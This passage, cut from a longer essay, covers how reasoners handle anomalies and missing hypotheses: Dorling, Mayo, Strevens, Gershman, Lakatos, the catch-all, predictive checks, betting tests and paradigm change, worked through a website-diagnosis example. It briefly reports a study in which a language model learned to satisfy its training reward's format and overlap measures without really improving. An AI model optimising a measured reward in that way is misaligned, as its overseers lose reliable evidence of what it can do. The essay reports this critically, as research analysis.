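An anomaly can even raise the probability of the explanation that failed to predict it. The Einstein–de Haas experiment tested whether magnetism comes from circulating electric currents. The result differed from the prediction by a factor of two, and nobody could find the cause. Physicists still counted it as strong evidence for the currents, because an effect of roughly that size would have been very surprising without them. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing factor. Dorling's calculation slightly overstates the support, because it assumes that some unknown cause made the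 actual result quite likely, when an unknown cause could have changed the answer by almost any amount. The conclusion still holds if rival explanations made the result much less likely.

### Where the numbers come from

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo thinks that Dorling has described how astronomers assigned blame without showing that they were right to. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, points out that someone who swapped the theory's figures with the auxiliary claim's throughout his calculation would conclude, just as confidently, that Newton's theory had failed. Duhem asked how to find the false claim, and Mayo thinks the Bayesian answer only replaces his question with the question of which probabilities are correct. She also notes that giving Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 leaves just 0.1 for all the alternatives, including those nobody has thought of.

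Mayo distinguishes between having evidence that an auxiliary claim is false and lacking evidence that it is true. A claim earns support by passing a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. The claim about the Earth's rotation had not passed such a test, so the moon's acceleration was no reason to reject Newton's theory. But the acceleration didn't prove that tidal friction was responsible either, and Mayo thinks that giving the claim a probability of 0.003 treats the acceleration as proof.

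I think Mayo is right that the theorem cannot justify its own inputs. Dorling showed that his conclusion holds under large changes in the starting probabilities, but the figure of 1/50 is his estimate of what astronomers thought about theories they rejected, and it is hard to see how anyone could check it. However, an assistant that has to make a recommendation today cannot always wait for a severe test, and it can use the calculation to identify which quantities matter. Some of these are easier to check than the opinions of past astronomers. For example, a company can look up how often its backups run at night or how often its login service has failed.

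The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a version in 2001 that does not need a separate estimate for the rivals. He assumed that the anomaly affects the explanation only by ruling out the combination of T and A. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, gives the resulting formula:

P(T | E) = P(T) × [1 − P(A | T)] / [1 − P(A | T) × P(T)]

Here P(A | T) is the probability of the auxiliary claim if the explanation is true. If the explanation starts with a probability of 0.9, the formula lowers it to 0.89, 0.78 or 0.47 when P(A | T) is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, respectively. The explanation always loses some probability, and it loses more when the auxiliary claim is well supported. The share it loses is smaller if the explanation was well supported to begin with.

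Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's assumption is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. The algebra supports them, because the formula is correct only if the anomaly was exactly as probable under the patched explanation as it was, on average, under the rivals. In Dorling's example, the relative probabilities are 1 and about 0.41, so the full theorem gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.897, while the formula gives 0.78. Such exceptions should be common, because an observation usually reveals more than that a prediction failed, though Gershman describes them as probably rare. The formula helps show how a strong belief can survive an anomaly, but when the reasoner knows how well a rival does, it should use the full theorem.

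### What three anomalies add up to

Suppose the assistant gives overload a probability of 0.9 and the login fault 0.1, with no other candidates. Each of the website's three anomalies has a probability of 0.2 under overload, because overload needs a patch to explain it, and 0.8 under the login fault. Each anomaly therefore divides the odds on overload by 4:

9 → 2.25 → 0.5625 → 0.1406

These correspond to probabilities of 0.9, 0.69, 0.36 and 0.12. The assistant would be right to keep the overload explanation after the first anomaly, but should prefer the login fault after the second.

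An assistant can miss the combined effect of several anomalies even if it judges each one correctly on its own. It decides that a backup probably explains the slow pages at 4 a.m. and lowers its confidence in overload from 0.9 to 0.69. Since overload is still the better explanation, it treats the matter as closed. When the next anomaly arrives, it starts from 0.9 again, reaches 0.69 again, and keeps overload, so it never counts more than one patch against that explanation. It should carry the 0.69 forward instead, because finding a plausible patch does not restore the confidence that the anomaly removed.

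The figure of 0.12 also depends on an independence assumption, different from the one in Dorling's case. Under both the overload and login fault explanations, one anomaly must not make the next more likely. This can easily be wrong, because all three anomalies might come from the same faulty logs. Suppose that under overload there is a 20% chance of a logging fault that would produce all three anomalies, and that if the logs are sound, each anomaly still has a probability of 0.2. The probability of all three under overload is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2³, or about 0.206, instead of 0.008. Under the login fault it is still 0.8³, or 0.512.

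| How the assistant treats the anomalies | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them up as independent | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Judges each one afresh from 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Allows for one fault in the logs | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

If the three anomalies may share a cause, overload remains the better explanation. The local repair is right here because one patch, faulty logs, has a probability of 0.2 and covers all three. Allowing for faulty logs under the login fault as well only lowers the probability of overload to 0.75. The assistant can now check whether the logs are faulty by comparing them with page speeds recorded by an outside monitoring service. If the logs turn out to be sound, overload needs three separate patches again and its probability falls to 0.12.

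A shared cause can also favor the rival explanation. A failing login service might produce all three symptoms together with a probability of 0.8. If overload still needs a separate patch for each symptom, its probability then falls to 0.08. The number of anomalies is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. The assistant has to estimate how surprising the later anomalies are under each explanation, given the first.

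People seem to be sensitive to how many local repairs an explanation would need. In a 1983 experiment that Gershman describes, Weber and Crocker found that people revised a stereotype more when traits that contradicted it were spread over many members of a group than when a few members had them all. A single repair ("those few are unusual") can account for exceptions concentrated in a few members, but it would take many repairs to account for scattered ones.

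### When protection becomes immunity

In the last row of the table, the third anomaly makes overload slightly more probable. By then the assistant suspects the logs, and faulty logs were certain to produce another anomaly, while the login fault had only an 80% chance of doing so. If this continued, ten anomalies would raise the probability of overload to 0.94, higher than where it started. The calculation is valid, but it relies on faulty logs producing all ten anomalies, which a particular fault, such as a clock set to the wrong time zone, would not do. A general suspicion that something is wrong with the logs is compatible with any anomaly but makes no particular one likely, so each anomaly supports it much less than the calculation assumes.

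Gershman argues that even a perfectly rational reasoner would resist contrary evidence if it had a strong prior belief and tended to come up with auxiliary claims that made that evidence highly probable. People's resistance may therefore not be the failure of reasoning it looks like, though psychologists often attribute it to wishful thinking.

Gershman argues that the second condition follows from two features of everyday theories. One is sparsity, meaning that the reasoner expects only a few of the possible auxiliary claims to have a high probability but does not know in advance which. The other is determinism, meaning that each auxiliary claim either implies an observation or excludes it, with little randomness. An anomaly eliminates the claims that exclude it, and their probability shifts to the remaining claims. He says these remaining claims are the result of rational inference, even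 though they may look like excuses made up for the occasion.

Some evidence supports both features. When Perfors and Navarro asked people to suggest rules that might pick out numbers between 1 and 1,000, 83% of the rules covered at most a fifth of the numbers. Schulz and Sommerville showed four-year-olds a cause that worked only some of the time, and the children inferred that something hidden was blocking it.

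Gershman's model then treats the anomaly as certain under the patched explanation, which seems to overstate how well the explanation predicted it. The probability of slow pages at 4 a.m. under overload should be an average over all possible patches, weighted by how probable each was before the anomaly. If patches that would slow the pages had a fifth of the total probability, then overload predicted the anomaly with a probability of 0.2, even if those patches are the only ones left afterwards. The overstatement is harmless if the rivals needed the same patches, because it cancels out when the explanations are compared, but it is a serious mistake if a rival needed none, as in the website example.

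Strevens's formula shows how reasonable protection of a theory T differs from immunity to evidence. Let A be the claim that a source is reliable, and suppose the source contradicts T. If T is true, the source must be unreliable, so P(A | T) drops to zero. Under the formula, a second contrary report from that source then does not change the probability of T.

A local repair can be reasonable. In the 1920s, Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson disagreed about whether certain materials emitted charged particles when bombarded with radiation. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen, but Rutherford's did not. Rutherford had reason to doubt Pettersson's assistants, and his colleague James Chadwick tested them. They reported flashes at the same rate even when no particles could have been emitted. The claim that the assistants were unreliable had protected Rutherford's view, but it could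 have turned out to be false.

A local repair makes a belief immune to correction when it discredits every source that could show the repair to be wrong, as happens in a conspiracy theory. Someone who denies the Holocaust has to explain why the Jewish population of Europe fell by six million. If he claims they emigrated, he has to explain the immigration statistics, and if he says the statistics are false, he has to explain who falsified them. Each repair needs another, and he can dismiss anyone who corrects him as part of the plot. Gershman says believing such a theory could be rational if its predictive power outweighed its complexity. That is true in principle, but most of this power comes from the facts the repairs were made to fit.

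Gershman argues for what follows if people's beliefs have the structure he describes. He does not claim to have shown that people are rational, and he acknowledges that wishful thinking could explain many of the same findings. Nobody had yet measured people's starting beliefs and auxiliary claims systematically enough to decide between the two explanations. His model also has no separate category for bad excuses. In it, a patch is "ad hoc" if it had a low probability beforehand and would make the anomaly likely if true, which applies equally to the Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses.

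### Does the patch predict anything new?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test that does not need probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his theory as a radical revision of Karl Popper's way of distinguishing science from non-science. Popper held that a theory is scientific if observations could refute it. Lakatos accepted that scientists routinely protect theories from refutation, and asked whether they do it well.

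Lakatos judged series of theories, which he called research programmes, rather than single theories. A programme's hard core is the set of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws. When predictions fail, they instead change the auxiliary claims around the core, which form its protective belt. The programme is progressive if each change predicts some new fact and observers confirm at least some of these predictions. Otherwise it is degenerating. *Science as Successful Prediction*, an extract from his 1970 work, counts a new theory as acceptable only if it leads to the discovery of novel facts.

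Neptune met both conditions, but the nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse's explanation of fossils did not. Gosse believed God had created the world in 4004 BC, and when fossils suggested it was much older, he proposed that God had created the fossils too. This removes the conflict, but it doesn't tell anyone what to expect from the next excavation.

Bayes' theorem explains why the test usually works. A patch makes an explanation less probable because the patch itself was improbable, and a successful prediction can make the patch probable. Le Verrier's prediction came within a degree of Neptune, which a random guess along the path of the planets would do only about once in 180 attempts. Once Galle had seen the planet, astronomers had independent evidence for it, so assuming it no longer made their explanation less probable. In the website example, suppose an engineer finds the backup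 on the schedule, and a backup was equally likely whichever explanation is true. Overload now implies the slow pages at 4 a.m., and its probability rises from 0.12 to about 0.4. If the engineer confirms all three patches, the probability returns to at least 0.9.

Lakatos's test is therefore good practical advice. Before accepting "a backup runs at night", the assistant should ask what else would be true if it did, such as pages loading quickly on a night when the backup is switched off. But the test is less reliable for deciding which explanation to believe.

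Some correct local repairs predict nothing new. A sensor can fail once and then work normally, and a reasoner that rejected "that reading was a mistake" because it made no new predictions would mistake ordinary noise for a discovery. The reasoner should still count how often it uses this repair, because it is suspicious if the sensor fails every time the explanation faces conflicting evidence.

"Novel" is also hard to define. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein's theory accounted for it, so if a novel fact must be previously unknown, he would get no credit for explaining it. Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar suggested counting a fact as novel if the theorist had not used it to construct the theory. This is closer to the Bayesian treatment, where the date of an observation is irrelevant. A theory adjusted to fit a fact gets little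 support from it, because the theorist could have adjusted the theory to fit a different fact.

A more damaging objection is that the test justifies keeping too many theories. As Mayo notes, Lakatos conceded that supporters can defend any hard core in a progressive way if they find the right auxiliary claims. The test also has no deadline. The Vulcan hypothesis implied new facts in 1860, and its supporters could always hope that the next eclipse would reveal the planet. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, argued that if a degenerating programme can always recover, then the test never requires a scientist to abandon one.

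A reasoner that uses probabilities does not need a deadline for abandoning an explanation, because each failed check on a patch lowers the probability of the explanation that needed the patch. With the probability of overload at 0.12, the assistant can recommend fixing the login service first and still have an engineer check the backup schedule, which would take a few minutes.

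## How can a reasoner tell that the right explanation is missing from its list?

The calculations so far assumed that either overload or the login fault was slowing the website. Suppose the real cause is one the assistant has never considered. Pages for logged-in users show product recommendations from another company's server, which stalls when it rebuilds its index at the start of some hours. These stalls could slow pages at 4 a.m. and would affect only logged-in users, and doubling the company's own servers would not help. The three anomalies that favoured the login fault over overload are therefore equally good evidence for this cause, which was not on the list.

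Statisticians call it misspecification when the truth lies outside the set of hypotheses a reasoner can consider. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of machine learning in physics, defines it as P* ∉ {Pθ : θ ∈ Θ}, where P* is the process that produces the data and each Pθ is the reasoner's statistical model with its adjustable quantities set to θ. Because P* includes causes as well as observable results, a model that reproduces all the data through the wrong mechanism is still misspecified, and no test against that data will reveal the error.

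### Why updating raises no alarm

For a list of hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ) / [P(E | H₁) P(H₁) + … + P(E | Hₙ) P(Hₙ)]

The denominator in Bayes' rule rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the evidence had been a million times less probable under every hypothesis on the list, that factor would cancel and the resulting probabilities would stay the same. Updating depends on how well the hypotheses predict the evidence relative to one another, so it cannot show that they all predict it badly.

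Suppose the assistant times the slow spells, and ten in a row begin within the first three minutes of an hour. If overload is the cause, a spell is equally likely to begin at any minute, so each such start has a probability of 3/60, or 0.05. Suppose the login fault raises that probability to 0.1, because people tend to log in on the hour. Each spell then doubles the odds of the login fault relative to overload, and ten spells multiply them by 1,024.

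| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of ten such starts | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | 0.12 | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0001 |
| Login fault | 0.88 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.9999 |

The assistant is now almost certain of an explanation under which its evidence was a one-in-ten-billion coincidence.

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) shows that after n observations, the probability of a hypothesis H is roughly proportional to P(H) × exp(−n[d(H) − d*]). Here d(H) measures how far H's predictions are from the truth, as the average, per observation, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the probability under H. The smallest such distance on the list is d*. If every slow spell begins on the hour, the distance is ln 10, or 2.30, for the login fault and ln 20, or 3.00, for overload. The difference is ln 2, so each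 spell doubles the odds of the login fault over overload. The value of d*, here 2.30, would reveal that the right explanation is missing, but the formula subtracts it, so the resulting probabilities don't reflect it.

The hypothesis the reasoner settles on may be of little use, since even the one closest to the truth on its list can be badly wrong about what the reasoner wants to know. The reasoner also cannot foresee this failure. A classical theorem guarantees that its beliefs will converge on the truth if the truth is on its list and the data are informative enough. Because the reasoner is certain that the truth is on its list, it gives zero probability to data that would prevent this convergence.

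### What does "something else" predict?

In a 1962 discussion reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician George Barnard told Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, that probabilities add up to one only if the reasoner has listed every possible hypothesis. Barnard thought nobody could ever do that. Savage replied that one can always complete the list with "something else", though he admitted that the probability of any particular result under it would be vague. This extra entry is called the catch-all, and it is the hypothesis that none of the explanations considered so far is true.

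The vagueness matters a great deal. Suppose the assistant had given the catch-all a probability of 0.01 before timing the slow spells. If it assumes that each spell had a 0.5 chance of beginning on the hour under "something else", the ten spells raise the catch-all's probability to 0.99999. If it assumes a chance of 0.05, as for a cause with no connection to the clock, the probability falls to about 1 in 90,000. The assistant has no basis for either estimate of that chance, because it does not know what the other cause is. Gelman and Shalizi make the same point against statisticians who regard the catch-all as a small technical repair. They argue that even if someone could calculate what it predicts, including it would usually change the results substantially.

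The philosopher Abner Shimony, who discussed the catch-all in 1970, preferred not to give it a definite probability. Wesley Salmon thought that working out what the catch-all predicts would require foreseeing the future of science. He recommended comparing only the theories at hand, by the ratio of their probabilities. The catch-all then drops out, because it appears only in the denominator of Bayes' theorem, which cancels in the ratio. This is a sound way to choose between overload and the login fault, but it leaves open whether to believe either.

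Deciding how much probability to set aside for unlisted explanations is a separate difficulty. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Kyle Stanford argued that scientists studying the fundamental workings of nature have good reason to expect that they have missed an explanation. They often accept a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among the candidates. Yet they have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that a parent's organs shed particles that collect in the reproductive cells and shape the offspring. According to Stanford, he never considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

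Michael Devitt replies that scientific methods have improved, so earlier failures say less about present theories. Stanford answers that modern science may have become worse at producing alternatives, since funding and peer review favour safe projects. The historical record seems too short to settle this for fundamental physics. The assistant is better placed because it can check what caused earlier faults. If 30 of the company's last 200 faults had a cause missing from the engineers' first list, 0.15 is a reasonable starting probability for the catch-all. But the assistant still can't learn from that record what the catch-all predicts.

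### Checking the fit without a rival

Gelman and Shalizi look for the alarm outside Bayes' theorem. Their main tool is the posterior predictive check, which compares a fitted statistical model with the data directly:

1. Fit the model to the observed data y, which gives a probability for each setting θ of its adjustable quantities.
2. Simulate many new data sets, called yʳᵉᵖ, as if the fitted model were true. Their distribution is p(yʳᵉᵖ | y) = ∫ p(yʳᵉᵖ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ.
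3. Choose a number T that summarizes some feature of a data set.
4. Find how often T(yʳᵉᵖ) is at least as extreme as T(y).

For the website, T could be the number of slow spells, out of ten, that begin on the hour. A simulation based on the login fault would typically produce one, and would produce ten only once in ten billion runs. The assistant can tell that its explanation fits the evidence poorly without naming an alternative or saying what one would predict.

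Gelman used such a check when he and the political scientist Gary King studied what happens when American states redraw their electoral districts. They started with the usual statistical model, which assumes that redrawing shifts the bias towards one party by a constant amount. When they graphed the data against the model, they saw that this assumption was wrong, because bias before an election predicted bias afterwards much better in states that had not redrawn their districts. They then fitted a new model without the assumption and found that the main effect of redrawing was to reduce bias towards either party. The graph showed that the usual model was wrong before they had an alternative, and its shape suggested what the alternative should be.

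Gelman and Shalizi think science also works this way on a larger scale. By the start of the twentieth century, before relativity and quantum mechanics existed, Mercury's orbit and several other anomalies had shown that Newtonian physics had to change.

A check can detect only failures that affect the quantity it measures. If the assistant had chosen the average length of the slow spells as T, the login fault might have passed easily. Using the same data to fit a model and to test it also makes the test more lenient. Suppose the assistant estimates the share of spells that begin on the hour under the login fault from the ten spells, instead of fixing it, and treats every share as equally likely beforehand. The fitted model then produces ten out of ten in 52% of simulations, so the check raises no alarm. Statisticians have proposed several corrections and disagree about which is best. In *Comment*,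 a response to one such proposal, Gelman (2008) puts less weight on that choice. He knows in advance that the model is wrong, so he uses checks to find out where it differs from the data and does not need a test with a fixed rate of false alarms.

That attitude suits social science, where every model is an approximation and enough data will refute any of them. It helps less when the assistant has to decide whether a particular misfit is bad enough to justify reconsidering the diagnosis.

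### How physicists look for what they have missed

Physicists make such decisions regularly, and Cruz-Martinez and colleagues sort their tests into three families. Tests of fit check whether real data look like data from the model. One version trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to distinguish real data from simulated data. If the classifier does better than chance, the model is detectably wrong. In data splitting, physicists fit a model in one regime and test its predictions in another. Cosmologists, for instance, fit their standard model to radiation from the early universe and use it to predict how fast the universe is expanding now. The prediction disagrees with direct measurements, and nobody has established whether the cause is new physics or an error in the measurements. In a closure test, physicists generate artificial data from a law they have chosen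 and check whether their method recovers it, which provides little information about laws nobody has thought of.

The review adds that a failed test rarely reveals which part of a chain of theory, simulation and instruments is at fault (Duhem's problem again). In 2011 the OPERA experiment appeared to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light, and the cause was faulty timing equipment. In 2014 the BICEP2 telescope team announced gravitational waves from the early universe, and the signal turned out to be dust in our own galaxy. But in 1998 two teams trying to measure how quickly the universe's expansion was slowing found that it was speeding up. After they and others searched for errors in the measurements, physicists changed their account of the universe.

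Particle physicists guard against flukes by requiring a result that chance would produce only about three times in ten million. Results that met only weaker thresholds have misled them. In 2003, a claimed particle made of five quarks had a significance of 4.6 standard deviations, but it failed to appear again. Rare events can still support a theory if they happen about as often as it predicts. Black hole mergers are rare, for example, and physicists detect them at about the predicted rate. An alarm for a missing explanation should therefore respond to events that happen at a different rate, or in different circumstances, than the known explanations predict.

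The same review warns against explaining away a discrepancy too soon. Physicists can add adjustable terms that absorb the discrepancy. This makes sense for an instrument they don't want to study further, but it could also hide a discovery.

### Betting against the explanation

Unlike predictive checks, a test based on betting does not use the same data twice, and it lets the reasoner stop at any time. The assistant sets up a second predictor, which can be a simple rule that learns from past data and has no theory of the cause. Before each observation, the explanation and the predictor each assign a probability to every possible outcome. Afterwards, the assistant divides the predictor's probability for the actual outcome by the explanation's and multiplies the ratio into a running product.

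Suppose the explanation gives an event a probability of 0.1 each time and the predictor gives it 0.5. If the event occurs three times in a row, the product is (0.5/0.1)³, or 125. A gambler who started with one dollar and repeatedly bet everything, at odds that are fair if the explanation is true, would then have $125. Each time the event occurs, the gambler's money is multiplied by 5, and each time it doesn't, by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the explanation is true, the average factor is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (0.5/0.9), which is 1, so the gambler expects neither to gain nor to lose.

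The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in a game like this, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches c times the starting amount is at most 1/c. A gambler who starts with one dollar and stops on reaching c dollars would have an expected total of at least c times the chance of getting there, and in a fair game that total cannot exceed the starting dollar. So if the explanation is true, the product has at most a 1/125 chance of ever reaching 125, however long the assistant keeps watching. The probability that the explanation is true is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible the explanation was to begin with.

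The betting test lets the assistant avoid using a catch-all. The assistant needs a predictor that does better than its explanations, but it doesn't have to claim that the predictor is true or represents everything it has failed to consider. A bad predictor loses money and raises no alarm. To test its whole list, the assistant can run a separate bet against each explanation and sound the alarm only when all the products have reached 125. If any explanation on the list is true, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/125.

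A simple predictor for the slow spells uses Laplace's rule. If k of n spells have begun on the hour, it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. After three spells that all began on the hour, the product is 250 against the login fault and 2,000 against overload. The assistant could have warned on the third spell that the right explanation might be missing from its list, when updating was only making it more confident in the login fault.

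But the assistant would have had to decide beforehand to bet on the first three minutes of the hour. If it noticed the pattern first and calculated afterwards, the bound would not apply, because one can nearly always find some pattern in hindsight. It can instead divide its dollar equally among all 20 three-minute stretches of the hour. The winning bet is then worth a twentieth as much, so the assistant's total against the login fault is only about 100 after four spells, but it passes 800 on the fifth. Spreading the bets delays the alarm by two spells here, and the delay grows with the number of patterns covered.

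Betting works poorly against explanations that can fit any result. If the login fault allows any share of spells to begin on the hour, the predictor has to beat the version that fits best in hindsight. A share of 100% fits ten out of ten perfectly, so the product never exceeds 1. A win also counts against the explanation and its auxiliary claims taken together, so an incorrect clock on the company's servers could produce the same alarm.

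### Moving to a different set of hypotheses

An alarm signals that the reasoner's list is inadequate but does not supply a new one. The economist Pietro Ortoleva's *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012) describes a reasoner that changes its whole set of beliefs after sufficiently improbable news. The reasoner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to everything it considers possible. It also assigns probabilities to other priors it might have held. If the news has a probability above a threshold ε, the reasoner updates its prior by Bayes' theorem. Otherwise, it uses the theorem to update the probabilities of the priors, adopts the most probable one, and updates that prior with the news.

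Let ε be 0.005. Under the assistant's current prior (0.88 for the login fault and 0.12 for overload), two spells in a row on the hour have a probability of 0.009, which is above ε, so the assistant carries on as usual. Three have a probability of 0.0009, which is below ε and triggers a review. Suppose the ranking gives the current prior a weight of 0.95 and gives the other 0.05 to a prior that assigns substantial probability to outside suppliers as the cause. Under that second prior, three such spells have a probability of 0.1. Multiplying weight by probability gives 0.00085 for the current prior and 0.005 for the second, so the assistant switches to the second.

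A reasoner that combined both priors from the start would have moved towards the suppliers gradually. Ortoleva's reasoner ignores them until something very unlikely happens, which saves effort and could explain why people sometimes change their minds abruptly. Whether news crosses the threshold depends on how finely the reasoner describes it. Any exact sequence of eight fair coin tosses has a probability of 0.004, so a reasoner that records every toss will soon start a review even if nothing is wrong. This does little harm because the reasoner will usually choose the same prior again. A more serious limitation is that the new prior must already be in the ranking, so a reasoner that has never thought of the recommendation server cannot switch to it.

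In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism, for a reasoner that has just thought of a new possibility. The reasoner lowers the probabilities of the old possibilities in proportion, so the ratios among them stay the same. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. If the assistant gives the recommendation server a probability of 0.3, the probability of the login fault falls from 0.88 to 0.62 and that of overload from 0.12 to 0.08.

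Keeping the ratios between the old explanations' probabilities makes sense if the new possibility has no bearing on which of those explanations is true. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have argued that it sometimes does, and therefore that rationality does not always require keeping them. Suppose the assistant learns that automated programs can flood a website with requests at night, which it had never considered. This makes overload at 4 a.m. more plausible without making the login fault more plausible, so the ratio between them should change.

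*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) connects this kind of rule with the catch-all. Its reasoner keeps a catch-all on its list and represents it with a set of probability assignments, because no single assignment would be justified. When someone proposes a new theory, the reasoner splits the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and keeps the ratios between the older hypotheses' probabilities the same.

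*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that a reasoner with this flexibility is no longer guaranteed to converge on the truth, even if someone proposes the true theory, because false theories can keep arriving, each made to fit everything observed so far. The article restores a version of the guarantee by giving a new theory no credit for data that were already known. But then Einstein's theory would get no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, which is the same objection that Lakatos's test faced. An assistant that can produce new explanations in seconds probably needs the stricter rule more than a physicist does, because its explanations are much more likely to be tailored to the data.

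### Attempts to automate the alarm

In machine learning, an early version of this problem concerned classifiers that are confidently wrong. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called such errors unknown unknowns. A classifier trained on pictures of only black dogs and lighter cats may confidently label a white dog as a cat. Because the classifier's confidence doesn't reveal these errors, the researchers grouped similar cases and had a person check some from each group. An algorithm directed more of the checking to the groups that had produced the most errors. The method finds gaps in the training data, but a person has to recognize each error.

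Olivieri and Hernández (2026), in *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*, address the more closely related question of whether a system can tell when to adjust a theory within its existing language and when to add to that language. They borrow from sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics that studies when local descriptions fit together into a global one. Their method fits each candidate theory separately to data from a familiar regime, such as low speeds, and from a new one, such as speeds near that of light. It then checks whether the two fitted versions agree at the speeds in between. A candidate's "obstruction" score is a weighted sum of its prediction errors, this disagreement, any violations of known constraints, any failure to recover the old theory where that theory worked, and a penalty for new concepts. The method selects the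 candidate with the lowest score.

In one example, the rule that velocities add up scores 3.870. Adjusting it with extra terms lowers the score to 0.771, and Einstein's rule, which adds a maximum speed, scores 0.401. On 30 test cases from six areas of physics, the method chose the intended theory in 27 and correctly chose between an adjustment and an extension in all 30. But ranking candidates only by their errors in the new regime also found the intended theory in 27 cases, and it chose correctly between an adjustment and an extension in 27. The rest of the method therefore added three correct answers, all about the type of change, on a benchmark that the researchers built by hand.

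Olivieri and Hernández's method also does not detect a missing explanation. It receives three to five candidates, including the right one, and always picks the best, so it shares the weakness of ordinary updating. A cutoff on the score would not easily fix this. Lower scores are better, but the correct theory of radiation from hot objects scores 0.990, while the wrong theory about velocities scores 0.771. Any fixed cutoff that accepted the correct radiation theory would also accept the wrong velocity theory if Einstein's rule were missing from the list. Olivieri and Hernández acknowledge that they supply the candidates and leave generating new ones to future work.

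Language models can propose candidate explanations, and Cruz-Martinez and colleagues expect them to be useful for exploring many ways a model might be wrong. But they say such systems seem to lack the judgement to tell which of a hundred plausible explanations deserves attention.

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, trained a language model to describe what knowledge it lacks. When a question is beyond its knowledge, the model should write a certificate that names the gap between fields, lists the concepts it needs, suggests a search query and states how confident it is that it lacks the knowledge. Sahoo had Qwen3-14B write 7,347 questions that each combine two fields, such as biology and economics, and then trained the same model to answer them with certificates. Half of the reward depended on word overlap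 between the search query and a reference list of concepts, 30% on listing at least three concepts, and 20% on using the correct format.

On 735 new questions of the same kind, 99.46% of the certificates had the correct format and most listed at least four concepts, so the model had learned what the reward measured. But in a separate comparison on 100 questions, training raised word overlap with the reference concepts only from 0.0421 to 0.0436 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 27% of the answers improved. Sahoo also trained a classifier to distinguish known material, known gaps and unknown unknowns by how much a model's answers vary when someone rephrases the question. The classifier was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

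The synthetic questions are the main weakness. A model that has learned both biology and economics may be able to answer a question that combines them, and Sahoo does not report checking that the model couldn't. The same model wrote the questions, so they involve fields and concepts it could already name, which makes them a poor substitute for questions that require concepts it lacks. Every question in the certificate evaluation also called for a certificate, so a model that issued one every time would score just as well. A more informative test would mix answerable questions with ones that people had confirmed the model gets wrong, and would count how often the certificate correctly names the missing knowledge.

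## When is it worth searching for a new explanation?

An alarm gives the assistant a reason to doubt its list of explanations. To find a better list, engineers have to inspect suppliers, read logs and test components, and they may find nothing. Whether to start therefore depends on the time and money a search would take, as well as on probabilities. Li and colleagues, who distinguish the four readings of an anomaly, built their artificial world to study this decision.

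### A game that puts a price on new explanations

In each game of the Structural Revision Environment, the learner sees one position at a time and predicts its label. It starts with threshold rules as its only kind of explanation. The labels come from one of four processes, which the learner isn't told: a threshold with only noise (40% of games), a threshold with one or two real exceptions (20%), a threshold that moves once (15%), or an interval (25%). Labels flip at random in all four.

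Each round adds to the score the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the label that appeared. A probability of 0.9 adds −0.11 and a probability of 0.5 adds −0.69, so better predictions lose fewer points. The learner can do one of four things before it predicts:

- **Carry on** with threshold rules, which is free.
- **Patch** a position, for 0.1 to 2 points. The learner then predicts that position's label only from the labels it has seen there.
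- **Expand**, for 0.5 to 16 points. The learner switches to a predictor that considers all four processes and rereads the whole history.
- **Wait**, for 0.1 points. The game announces the next position in advance, and the learner sees its label before choosing among the other three.

The price of expanding and the number of rounds left vary independently of the observations, so the same evidence can appear when the price is low or high. There are also matched games in which all four processes share the same positions and random flips. With only 7,352 possible hidden configurations, a computer can calculate the exact probability of each.

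### When a search pays for itself

Suppose H rounds are left and p is the probability that the learner needs the richer kind of rule. If it does need it, carrying on without it loses Δ points per round, so expanding saves HΔ. If it does not, the extra possibilities make its predictions slightly worse, by δ points per round, and expanding costs Hδ. Compared with never expanding, the expected gain is H[pΔ − (1 − p)δ]. Expanding is worthwhile when this exceeds its price c:

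H[pΔ − (1 − p)δ] > c, or equivalently p > (c/H + δ) / (Δ + δ)

The second form gives the probability at which searching becomes worthwhile. This threshold depends on c/H, where H is the number of remaining rounds, and one half has no special role in it.

In the website example, suppose a full audit of everything involved in loading a page costs $10,000. If the real cause is missing from the assistant's list, the company loses $1,000 a day by treating the wrong cause. If the real cause is on the list, the audit's extra monitoring wastes $100 a day. The company plans to replace the website in H days.

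| Days until the company replaces the website | Probability of a missing cause that justifies the audit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.39 |
| 90 | 0.19 |
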